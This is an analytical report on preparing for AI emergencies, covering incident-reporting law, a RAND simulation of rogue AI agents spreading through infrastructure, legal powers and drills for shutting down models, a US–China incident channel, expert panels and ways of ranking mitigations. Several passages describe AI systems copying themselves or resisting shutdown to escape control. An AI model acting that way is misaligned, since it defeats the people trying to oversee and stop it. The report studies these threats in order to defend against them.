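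Current law does little to close these gaps. In California, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act also defines serious incidents almost entirely by harm that has already happened. Under these definitions, a developer that discovered a hostile state had copied its best model could have no duty to tell anyone until the theft caused harm. The five-day rule in the EU Code should narrow the gap for companies that signed it.

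California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition would miss a series of smaller attacks with the same cause, whereas EU financial firms have to add up related computer failures and report them together. The narrow scope is partly deliberate. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records a dispute over whether incident management should include precaution or be purely reactive.

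The test was small, and the framework's designers also judged how well it worked. In an emergency, the framework's weakest part may be its opening question, which is whether AI was involved. It excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed AI's involvement. Assessors can record how confident they are, but in the first hours of a large cyberattack they may not know whether AI played a part. A strict assessor would then drop the case when a warning would be most useful.

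### Response: why attribution became the central need

RAND has explored those first hours by simulating a meeting of the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour simulation four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The four runs had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

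In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that there were similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had since spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

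Participants most needed to identify the attacker, because the right response to one would be wrong for another. They said they would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants would want China in a broad coalition. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a rogue AI would keep spreading.

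Participants therefore looked for steps they wouldn't regret, whoever the attacker was. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating suspect data centres, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale, and didn't know which ones to disconnect first. With no better list available, they started from Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

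They also asked for several things that the government would have to arrange beforehand:

- agreements with the companies that make and run robots, many of them foreign, on how to switch the machines off;
- communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised;
- ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis;
- a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would destroy equipment that responders needed.

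Experienced people made these requests, but the exercise doesn't show that any of the measures would work. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control, so the runs can't show how likely such an attack is. They also can't show how long it would take to identify the attacker, because the organisers supplied the correct attribution halfway through. The runs didn't rehearse a plan either, and participants thought the United States had neither developed one nor built what it would need to carry it out.

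Real incidents suggest that attribution could be slow, as it was after the July attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times) attributes them to patches for flaws that AI had found. But according to *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the failures to each other or to a malign actor, and even allies of President Trump accused his administration of lying or hiding the cause. If patches can cause this much confusion, a deliberate attack by an AI system that hides its tracks would probably cause more.

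### Powers to stop a model or a network

Officials who have identified the source still need the authority to act. The table shows some powers they could use.

| Power | Who decides | Main limit | Use against an AI system so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict foreign access to a model | US Commerce Department | Aimed at foreign users, not at the model itself | June 2026 |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | European Commission | Can't reach copies people have already downloaded | None publicly known |
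| Give emergency orders to grid operators | US Energy Secretary, once the president declares a grid security emergency | Each order lasts up to 15 days | None publicly known |
| Close wired communications | US president, after proclaiming war or a threat of war | A rogue AI may not count as a threat of war | None |

The June order to Anthropic shows that a government can get a cooperative company to switch off a model in about a day. The order applied to one developer that controlled its own servers. No law specifically empowers American officials to make every company running a dangerous model stop at once, so they would have to adapt laws meant for trade, war or electricity.

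Adapting them could produce odd results. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close radio stations and other transmitters in any national emergency, but to close wired networks only during war or a threat of war. On a plain reading, the president could shut down mobile phone masts more easily than the fibre cables that carry most internet traffic. Lawyers would probably argue about this during the crisis unless the government settles it beforehand.

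The European Commission's power is newer and more specific. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments. This procedure suits a fault that emerges over weeks, but it would be of little use for stopping a spreading system the same day unless the developer was willing to act before the procedure finished.

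### Recovery: who decides that the emergency is over?

In the United States, federal disaster aid runs mainly through FEMA under the Stafford Act, which was written with storms and earthquakes in mind. The act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A long blackout caused by software might not qualify. The president could instead declare an "emergency", which is defined more broadly but brings less long-term aid. Federal help is then limited to $5 million per emergency unless the president finds that more is needed immediately.

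No American agency has the specific job of certifying that a rogue AI is gone. After the incidents of 2026, the developers decided for themselves when to resume work. In a real loss of control, hospitals and banks would need someone to tell them when they could safely reconnect.

Investigators of AI incidents also have little authority. Under international aviation rules, states investigate crashes and serious near misses to learn from them, without assigning blame. The United States had a board that reviewed major cyberattacks, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's agreement.

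*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) outlines a national system for responding to AI incidents and learning from them. AI companies would define what counts as an incident and promptly report any that occur to a government agency, which would take steps to contain them. The companies would then have to improve their security. The proposal draws on nuclear power and other high-risk fields, but it illustrates the system only with a hypothetical email attack.

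### Calling another government

Participants in all four RAND runs wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, and wanted a way to arrange that cooperation in advance. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

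Other hazards have channels that work in more detail.

| | Washington–Moscow hotline | International Health Regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a call | The leaders' judgement | Four diseases in every case, other events if they meet two of four tests | Not published |
| Who answers | Operators and translators on duty day and night | The World Health Organization (WHO), and a national office that must always be reachable | Not published |
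| How often people practise | Test messages every hour | Regular exercises in some regions | No test announced |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text from the start, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a translated phone call. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. An AI channel would need both a direct link between leaders and a rule for when officials must notify the other side.

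The health rules define more precisely when a country must report. Every country must report any case of smallpox, SARS, a new type of human influenza or polio caused by the wild virus. For other events, officials answer four questions: is the impact on public health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of their assessment.

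This duty applies whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so officials don't need to know who caused it. An AI channel with the same rule would have been useful in the first half of RAND's simulation, before anyone knew who the attacker was. One country could have told the other that something was spreading through its power systems without accusing anyone. But doing so would also have revealed a weakness to a rival, which is a strong reason to delay.

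A legal duty to report an emergency doesn't guarantee a report either. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority, not through a formal notification. An AI company could similarly fail to tell its own government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the US and Chinese governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's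 threshold if it crossed the border, but might not meet Chan's.

The two governments had made little visible progress on these questions by the end of November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent leads on relations with China and has worked on the arrangement with Vice Premier He Lifeng. This indicates who is negotiating, but not who would answer an emergency call.

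After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what they were or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working.

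China may not answer a call even if a working channel exists. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. China has also suspended military talks to show displeasure, so a channel run by the armed forces could close when tension made it most useful. Triolo suggests giving the channel dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Engineers who already talk to each other about minor incidents would find it easier to report a major one, though only their leaders could decide to cut off a network.

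Regular test messages are the easiest part of the nuclear hotline to copy. Operators in Washington and Moscow have exchanged literary passages and other harmless texts for decades, which shows that the equipment works and that someone is on duty at the other end. Washington and Beijing could start exchanging test messages before they agree on any definitions or thresholds for AI emergencies.

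## How are mitigation options identified and assessed?

Operators in Washington and Moscow send test messages over their hotline every hour, so they learn whether it works before they need it. Planners for AI emergencies have few checks of this kind, and they must first identify measures to check. They can map the pathway to a catastrophe and look for points where people could interrupt it, or they can collect measures that others have already proposed or tried.

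### Drawing a pathway

Chin begins each pathway with a hazard, an event and a consequence, then fills in the steps between them as a flowchart. In the biological example, the hazard is a biological design tool, an AI model that helps researchers design things such as proteins. A developer builds and releases the tool. Somebody uses it to help design a pathogen, then produces and releases the pathogen, and people fall ill. Chin places measures at both ends of this chain. Developers can limit what the tool can do, and health services can make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

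The middle steps also suggest measures, because the attacker needs something for each one. The table works through Chin's chain this way.

| Step | What it requires | Measure that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds and releases the tool | Training data on dangerous pathogens | Leave those data out of training |
| An attacker designs a pathogen | Access to the tool | Check who the users are and what they ask for |
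| The attacker produces it | DNA, equipment and skill | Screen DNA orders |
| The attacker releases it | A way to expose many people | Police work, air filters in crowded buildings |
| The disease spreads | Close contact without protection | Respirators, rapid tests, vaccines |

Chin gives no probabilities, but made-up ones show how a chain like this helps. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting access to the tool and, if each previous step succeeds, a 20 percent chance of designing a working pathogen, a 20 percent chance of producing it and a 50 percent chance of releasing it. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percent. Halving any one of these numbers halves the total, so planners can intervene wherever it is cheapest. This calculation no longer holds if the attacker can bypass a step, for instance by buying DNA from a company that doesn't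 screen, so a useful diagram also has to include alternative routes.

When mitigation measures apply depends heavily on the pathway. Chin illustrates sudden loss of control with a fictional story in which a superintelligent AI system makes bioweapons and drones. Nearly all the measures for this pathway come before anyone has built the system, such as halting development when models get close to automating AI research. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is general ability, which is what people want from AI. The measures therefore come later, and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs. Someone who considers only sudden loss of control will think of little except prevention, which may help explain the empty cells in the RAND table.

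A chain of events is a poor model for disasters in which several small faults combine. For these, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst maps who controls what, then asks how each control action could go wrong. For example, an operator might never send a shutdown command, send it by mistake, send it after the model has copied itself, or end the shutdown before staff have found every copy. To prevent the last failure, a rule could forbid anyone from restarting a site until a second team has searched it.

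Chin draws only one scenario for each risk. A measure that would stop that scenario may have no effect on another, so planners would need to draw several.

### Catalogues of measures

Planners can also start from an existing list of measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025), part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists 831 measures taken from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. The team extracted every action meant to reduce the likelihood or impact of an AI risk. They did this by hand because the language models they tried sometimes invented, merged or left out measures.

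| Category | Measures | Share | Largest group within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | None |

The list contains few emergency measures. Incident response and recovery has 30 entries, or 4 percent, and four of the 13 frameworks have none. Even if all 30 counted as technical or logistical options, along with everything in the technical category, the total would be 131 entries, or 16 percent.

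Saeri and colleagues point out that the counts are a poor guide to importance. The counts depend partly on how finely each framework divides its advice. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries. The same term can also mean different things. "Red teaming" broadly means attacking a system to find its faults, but the methods and who should carry them out vary between frameworks. Most of the advice is for companies that build or deploy frontier models, which is a serious gap for emergency planning because hospitals and power companies would have to carry out many of the measures that limit harm.

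Frameworks list what people think organisations should do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, looked at what organisations did. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents and used an AI model to extract the responses, which it found in about 6,900 of them. Many responses did not fit the MIT headings, so the researchers added four:

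- correction and restriction, such as switching off a system or a feature;
- legal and regulatory enforcement;
- financial remedies and limits on market access;
- avoidance and denial.

These headings and two smaller additions to the old ones account for 40 percent of the labels the researchers assigned. The list drawn from frameworks therefore had no separate heading for much of what organisations do after an incident. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after becoming liable for a $482 refund.

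The title's question remains unanswered because the articles record companies' responses but seldom their results. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that denial limits a company's liability rather than the harm. Their examples, which include lawyers who cited invented court cases and a news company that published error-filled articles, are also far less serious than a catastrophe.

### Six criteria

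A measure found on a list or diagram still needs to be assessed. There is no agreed test for AI measures, but six criteria cover most of what an emergency planner needs to know.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Effect on the pathway | How much less likely or less severe is the harm if people carry out the measure? |
| Feasibility | Do the people responsible have the equipment, staff and legal authority? |
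| Speed | How long is it from the first warning until the measure takes effect, and how long does the harm take? |
| Collateral harm | Who else suffers, including when the alarm is false? |
| Reversibility | Can people undo the measure and its side effects? |
| Testability | Can people find out before an emergency whether it works? |

Collateral harm and reversibility deserve more weight in assessing AI mitigation options than in assessing fallout shelters. People who shelter from a false alarm lose an afternoon, but switching off a widely used model by mistake could stop thousands of businesses from operating.

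### A worked case: shutting down a data centre

Suppose a developer suspects that a model in one of its data centres is misbehaving. The developer has a plan to stop every job there that uses the model and to cut the power if commands fail. Staff rehearse the plan four times a year on a harmless model. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or a real incident.

A shutdown's effect on the pathway depends mostly on whether every copy of the model is on the site. If there is a 70 percent chance that they all are, and the shutdown reaches all the copies there 90 percent of the time, it stops the model completely in 63 percent of cases. Better equipment can improve the second figure but not the first. Actions that the model has already started may also continue. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment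 instruction to another system, which may complete the payment after the agent has stopped. It also reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the machines running their models. A good drill would therefore include a search for actions still in progress outside the site.

The plan is feasible for a developer that controls the site and wants to stop. A government facing an owner who refuses would have much more trouble. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. The realistic route is through the courts, and cutting power from the grid is at best a weak fallback. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection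 kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in late July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

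To measure speed, the developer needs to add up the time taken to notice, decide and act. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after a monitor's alert. A drill that starts when a manager gives the order would miss most of such a delay, so timing should start with a simulated alert that the staff on duty don't expect. The slowest drills also matter more than the average. If eight drills take under an hour and two take three hours, the developer should ask what a model could do in three hours.

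The main collateral harm falls on customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden loss of a model could disrupt their work overnight, and smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models. Developers normally protect customers from an outage by automatically moving the work to another site, but in this case that would restart the suspect model there. The Indian Express lists such backup systems among the reasons AI is hard to switch off. The developer could set the second site to run an older model instead, but would need to rehearse that as well.

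An orderly shutdown is technically easy to reverse, because the chips survive and a training run that saves its weights every hour loses at most an hour's work. Other obstacles to restarting can last longer. For example, Anthropic needed 19 days to restore Fable 5 after a government order.

Testability is the plan's greatest strength, and other industries have long experience with it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions arise. Engineers who design such systems use a simple approximation for the chance that one has a hidden fault at the moment somebody needs it:

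P ≈ λT / 2

λ is the average number of hidden faults that appear each year, and T is the time between tests in years. With one fault every ten years and one test a year, P is about 5 percent. Software in a data centre changes constantly, so faults probably appear more often. With one fault a year, P would be about 12 percent if staff tested every three months and about 4 percent if they tested every month. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff fix it at once.

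A shutdown procedure can pass many drills in a row and still be unreliable. One that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 drills in a row, which would take five years at four drills a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 successful drills in a row, so it would have to automate most of them.

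A harmless model also won't resist shutdown. The developer could have an agent simulate a model that tries to stay running, on a closed network, though a future model might be better at resisting. The drill is still worth running for any developer with its own data centre, because it costs little and exposes faults that staff can fix. It would be a weak basis for a government's plan until officials have a fast legal route and a way to deal with backup power.

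### What expert panels have found

Most AI measures have no drill records, so planners often ask experts instead. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to consult a group of experts without a meeting. Each expert answers the questions anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then change their answers. The process usually takes two to four rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons helps experts who misunderstood a question. Experts may still drift towards the majority without a good reason, so final agreement doesn't prove that the answers are accurate.

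*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a business-as-usual future, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

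Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. The table shows some of the largest reductions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
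| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent, were the other two that stayed above 10 percent.

The figures show how worried the panel was and that it expected mitigation to help somewhat, but they can't support a choice between specific measures, such as a shutdown drill and a stock of respirators. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work, and they deliberately kept the second scenario vague, so one expert may have imagined strict DNA screening while another imagined better audits. The difference between the columns is also an unreliable measure of the value of mitigation because a risk that starts at 22 percent can fall further than one that starts at 10 percent.

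A smaller panel did rate measures, but only for governance. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were uncertain whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them by the final round. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors were rated worst.

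The panel also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, which has held up so far. US lawmakers introduced at least three bills on controlling or stopping AI systems between July and September 2026, but the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a related one, ITPro reports. The low rating for mandatory audits may partly reflect this political difficulty, and audits could still be good at finding faults even if Congress won't require them. None of the 11 categories was an engineering measure, so the results have no direct bearing on whether containment or rollback would work.

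### How far to trust the panels

Both panels consisted of people who work on AI, and the larger one was partly self-selected. Saeri et al. invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Most of the panel's other members presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated are less likely to specialise in them or fill in the form. The researchers acknowledge this and add that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities.

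In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did. This difference doesn't show which group is right about AI, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, and they may know little about the technology.

The field is also small enough that the same people contribute to more than one study. Chin is a named contributor to the larger study, and so is Elie Alhajjar, who helped run the RAND one. Most of the larger study's named contributors served on its panel. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between sources with no contributors in common.

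A bigger problem is that the larger panel counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, would qualify even though it was a disaster for the American Gulf Coast rather than a global catastrophe. Popchanovska and colleagues mention that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value amid criticism of its AI, which might also qualify if falling share prices count as a loss. The Delphi researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

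The 12 percent for environmental harm could therefore mean mostly lost money, mostly deaths or both. An earlier forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and estimates from such tournaments for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Different definitions may explain much of the gap between those estimates and the panel's.

Averages can also mislead when experts disagree, and this panel disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. If nine experts say 2 percent and the tenth says 90 percent, the average is nearly 11 percent, which isn't close to what any of them believes. No one can combine the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe either, because the same event could belong to several of them and the researchers didn't ask about the total.

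Evidence from the field would be better, but it is hard to interpret. A researcher could use the incident databases to check whether the same harm recurs less often after a company withdraws a system than after it only apologises. But companies probably withdraw their worst systems, so withdrawal might look useless even if it helped. Drills avoid this problem because developers can schedule them whether or not anything has gone wrong.

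Drills could also show which experts to listen to. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, since used in nuclear safety, that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Before a drill, panel members could predict how long staff would take to find and stop every copy of a model, and the organisers could compare the predictions with the result. Saeri and colleagues have proposed a Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are, and it could ask for predictions like this from the first round.

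## How can options be ranked when the probabilities are unknown?

Better predictions from experts would show how well a measure is likely to work. But a government with a limited budget also has to choose between measures, and the standard rule is to start with the one that averts the most expected loss per dollar:

value for money = (reduction in probability × size of loss) / cost

A $10 million measure that cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 2 percent to 1.5 percent averts $50 million of expected loss, or $5 per dollar spent. A $1 million measure that averts $20 million of expected loss averts less in total but is the better buy, at $20 per dollar.

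ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, gives slightly different advice. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, organisations should rank risks by likelihood and impact, then divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. This could waste money if nobody knows a cheap way to reduce the largest risk, and planners would still need probabilities, as they would under the previous approach.

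### Ranking climate options by cost

Climate planners can rank many of their options without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In 2022 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, estimated the cost of different options per tonne of greenhouse gas avoided. Options costing $100 a tonne or less could at least halve global emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. The IPCC's *Cross-sectoral perspectives* chapter estimates their total potential at 32 to 44 billion tonnes, with more than half of it costing under $20 a tonne.

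Much of the potential for cheap emissions cuts comes from solar and wind power, energy efficiency, protecting natural ecosystems, and reducing methane from coal mines, oil and gas, and waste. Some options save money. Machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air cost $100 to $300 a tonne. A billion dollars therefore buys at least 50 million tonnes of reductions from the cheapest options, but only 3 to 10 million tonnes from the machines.

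The ranking works because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. If avoiding a tonne averts h dollars of expected loss, an option that costs c dollars per tonne averts h/c per dollar. Comparing two options gives

(h/c₁) / (h/c₂) = c₂/c₁

so h cancels out. Two planners who disagree completely about the danger of climate change can still agree on which option to buy first.

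The costs are also fairly well known, because people have already built wind farms and insulated houses. The IPCC drew on about 175 sources and used common definitions of cost and potential across all sectors. Even so, the IPCC warns in the notes to *Figure SPM.7* that ranking options by cost doesn't show the order in which countries should act. The figure leaves out side effects such as cleaner air, and obstacles other than cost. The potentials also can't always be added together, since a solar farm and a wind farm can't both replace the same coal plant.

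A cost per tonne is less useful for matters such as unlikely but severe outcomes. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how the panel has increasingly turned to other methods when scientists have less confidence in the information.

AI risk has no common unit for comparing options, as climate policy has with the tonne of carbon dioxide. Better security makes theft less likely, a rehearsed shutdown makes an incident shorter, and a respirator saves lives in an epidemic. To compare them, planners have to convert all three into expected loss, and then the probabilities no longer cancel out. Cost estimates are also incomplete. OpenAI has estimated how much computing power its new monitoring uses, but nobody has measured how much the monitoring reduces risk.

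Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis suits harms whose probability analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. When they can't, they may be tempted to leave the catastrophe out, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero and could badly distort the result.

### What would it be worth to reduce AI risk?

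Some economists have applied the standard rule to AI anyway, by assuming the missing numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

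His model has a single moment of danger, which could kill everyone, and a period beforehand in which people can spend money to reduce the risk. The main assumptions are below.

| Assumption | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | Half |
| Part of the removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate | Half |
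| Time until the danger | 10 years |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | 180 years of consumption |
| Value placed on future generations | None |

With these values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he concludes overall that the best amount is at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and over 20 percent in some scenarios.

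The baseline result in the March 2025 version is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. If people spend n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

R(n) = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years makes n equal to 1.58, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but it costs about $134,000 per person. The reason seems to be that the model compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten.

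If all ten years count, the same equations give zero spending at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP at about 5 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP only at about 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though those estimates were not for a ten-year period. Heavy spending could therefore still be justified, but only with a larger risk than his baseline, more effective measures or some concern for future generations.

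*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates how much consumption society should be willing to give up every year, forever, to gain the great wealth advanced AI could bring without any risk of extinction. It finds that even if the risk of extinction were 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption. The paper concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

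That result relies on several strong assumptions. In the baseline, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, so extinction would destroy a very rich future. The calculation discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year and assumes a moderate dislike of risk. It also assumes that the payment removes the danger entirely, which no known measure can do. The 10 percent is best read as a limit on what perfect safety would be worth, and a measure that removes a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

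A government can't use either calculation to choose between better security and more respirators, because both treat safety as a single product. Both also rely on an assumption about how much risk a dollar removes. Jones finds that spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

### Three options and three views of the risk

If nobody can defend one set of probabilities, planners can try several and see how the ranking changes. Suppose a government can afford one of three options that cost the same. The percentages in this example are invented.

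- Weight security removes 30 percent of the losses from stolen models.
- Rehearsed shutdown removes 25 percent of the losses from loss of control.
- Biological defences remove 20 percent of the losses from pandemics aided by open-weight models. They also remove 15 percent of the losses from stolen models, because some thieves would use a model to make a pathogen.

Let the total expected loss from these three pathways be 100 points. The government's advisers disagree about how to divide it, so they use three scenarios. In each, a different pathway accounts for 60 points and the other two for 20 each. The table shows how many points each option averts.

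| Option | Theft is the main risk | Loss of control is the main risk | Pandemics are the main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 0.30 × 60 = **18** | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 0.30 × 20 = 6 |
| Rehearsed shutdown | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 0.25 × 60 = **15** | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Biological defences | 0.20 × 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 13 | 0.20 × 20 + 0.15 × 20 = 7 | 0.20 × 60 + 0.15 × 20 = **15** |

Each option is best in one scenario, so the standard rule can't rank them until the advisers agree on a scenario. They can still compare each option's regret if they turn out to be wrong, which is the gap between what it averts and what the best option for that scenario would have averted. If the government buys biological defences and theft turns out to be the main risk, the regret is 18 − 13, or 5 points.

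| Option | Theft | Loss of control | Pandemics | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rehearsed shutdown | 13 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Biological defences | 5 | 8 | 0 | **8** |

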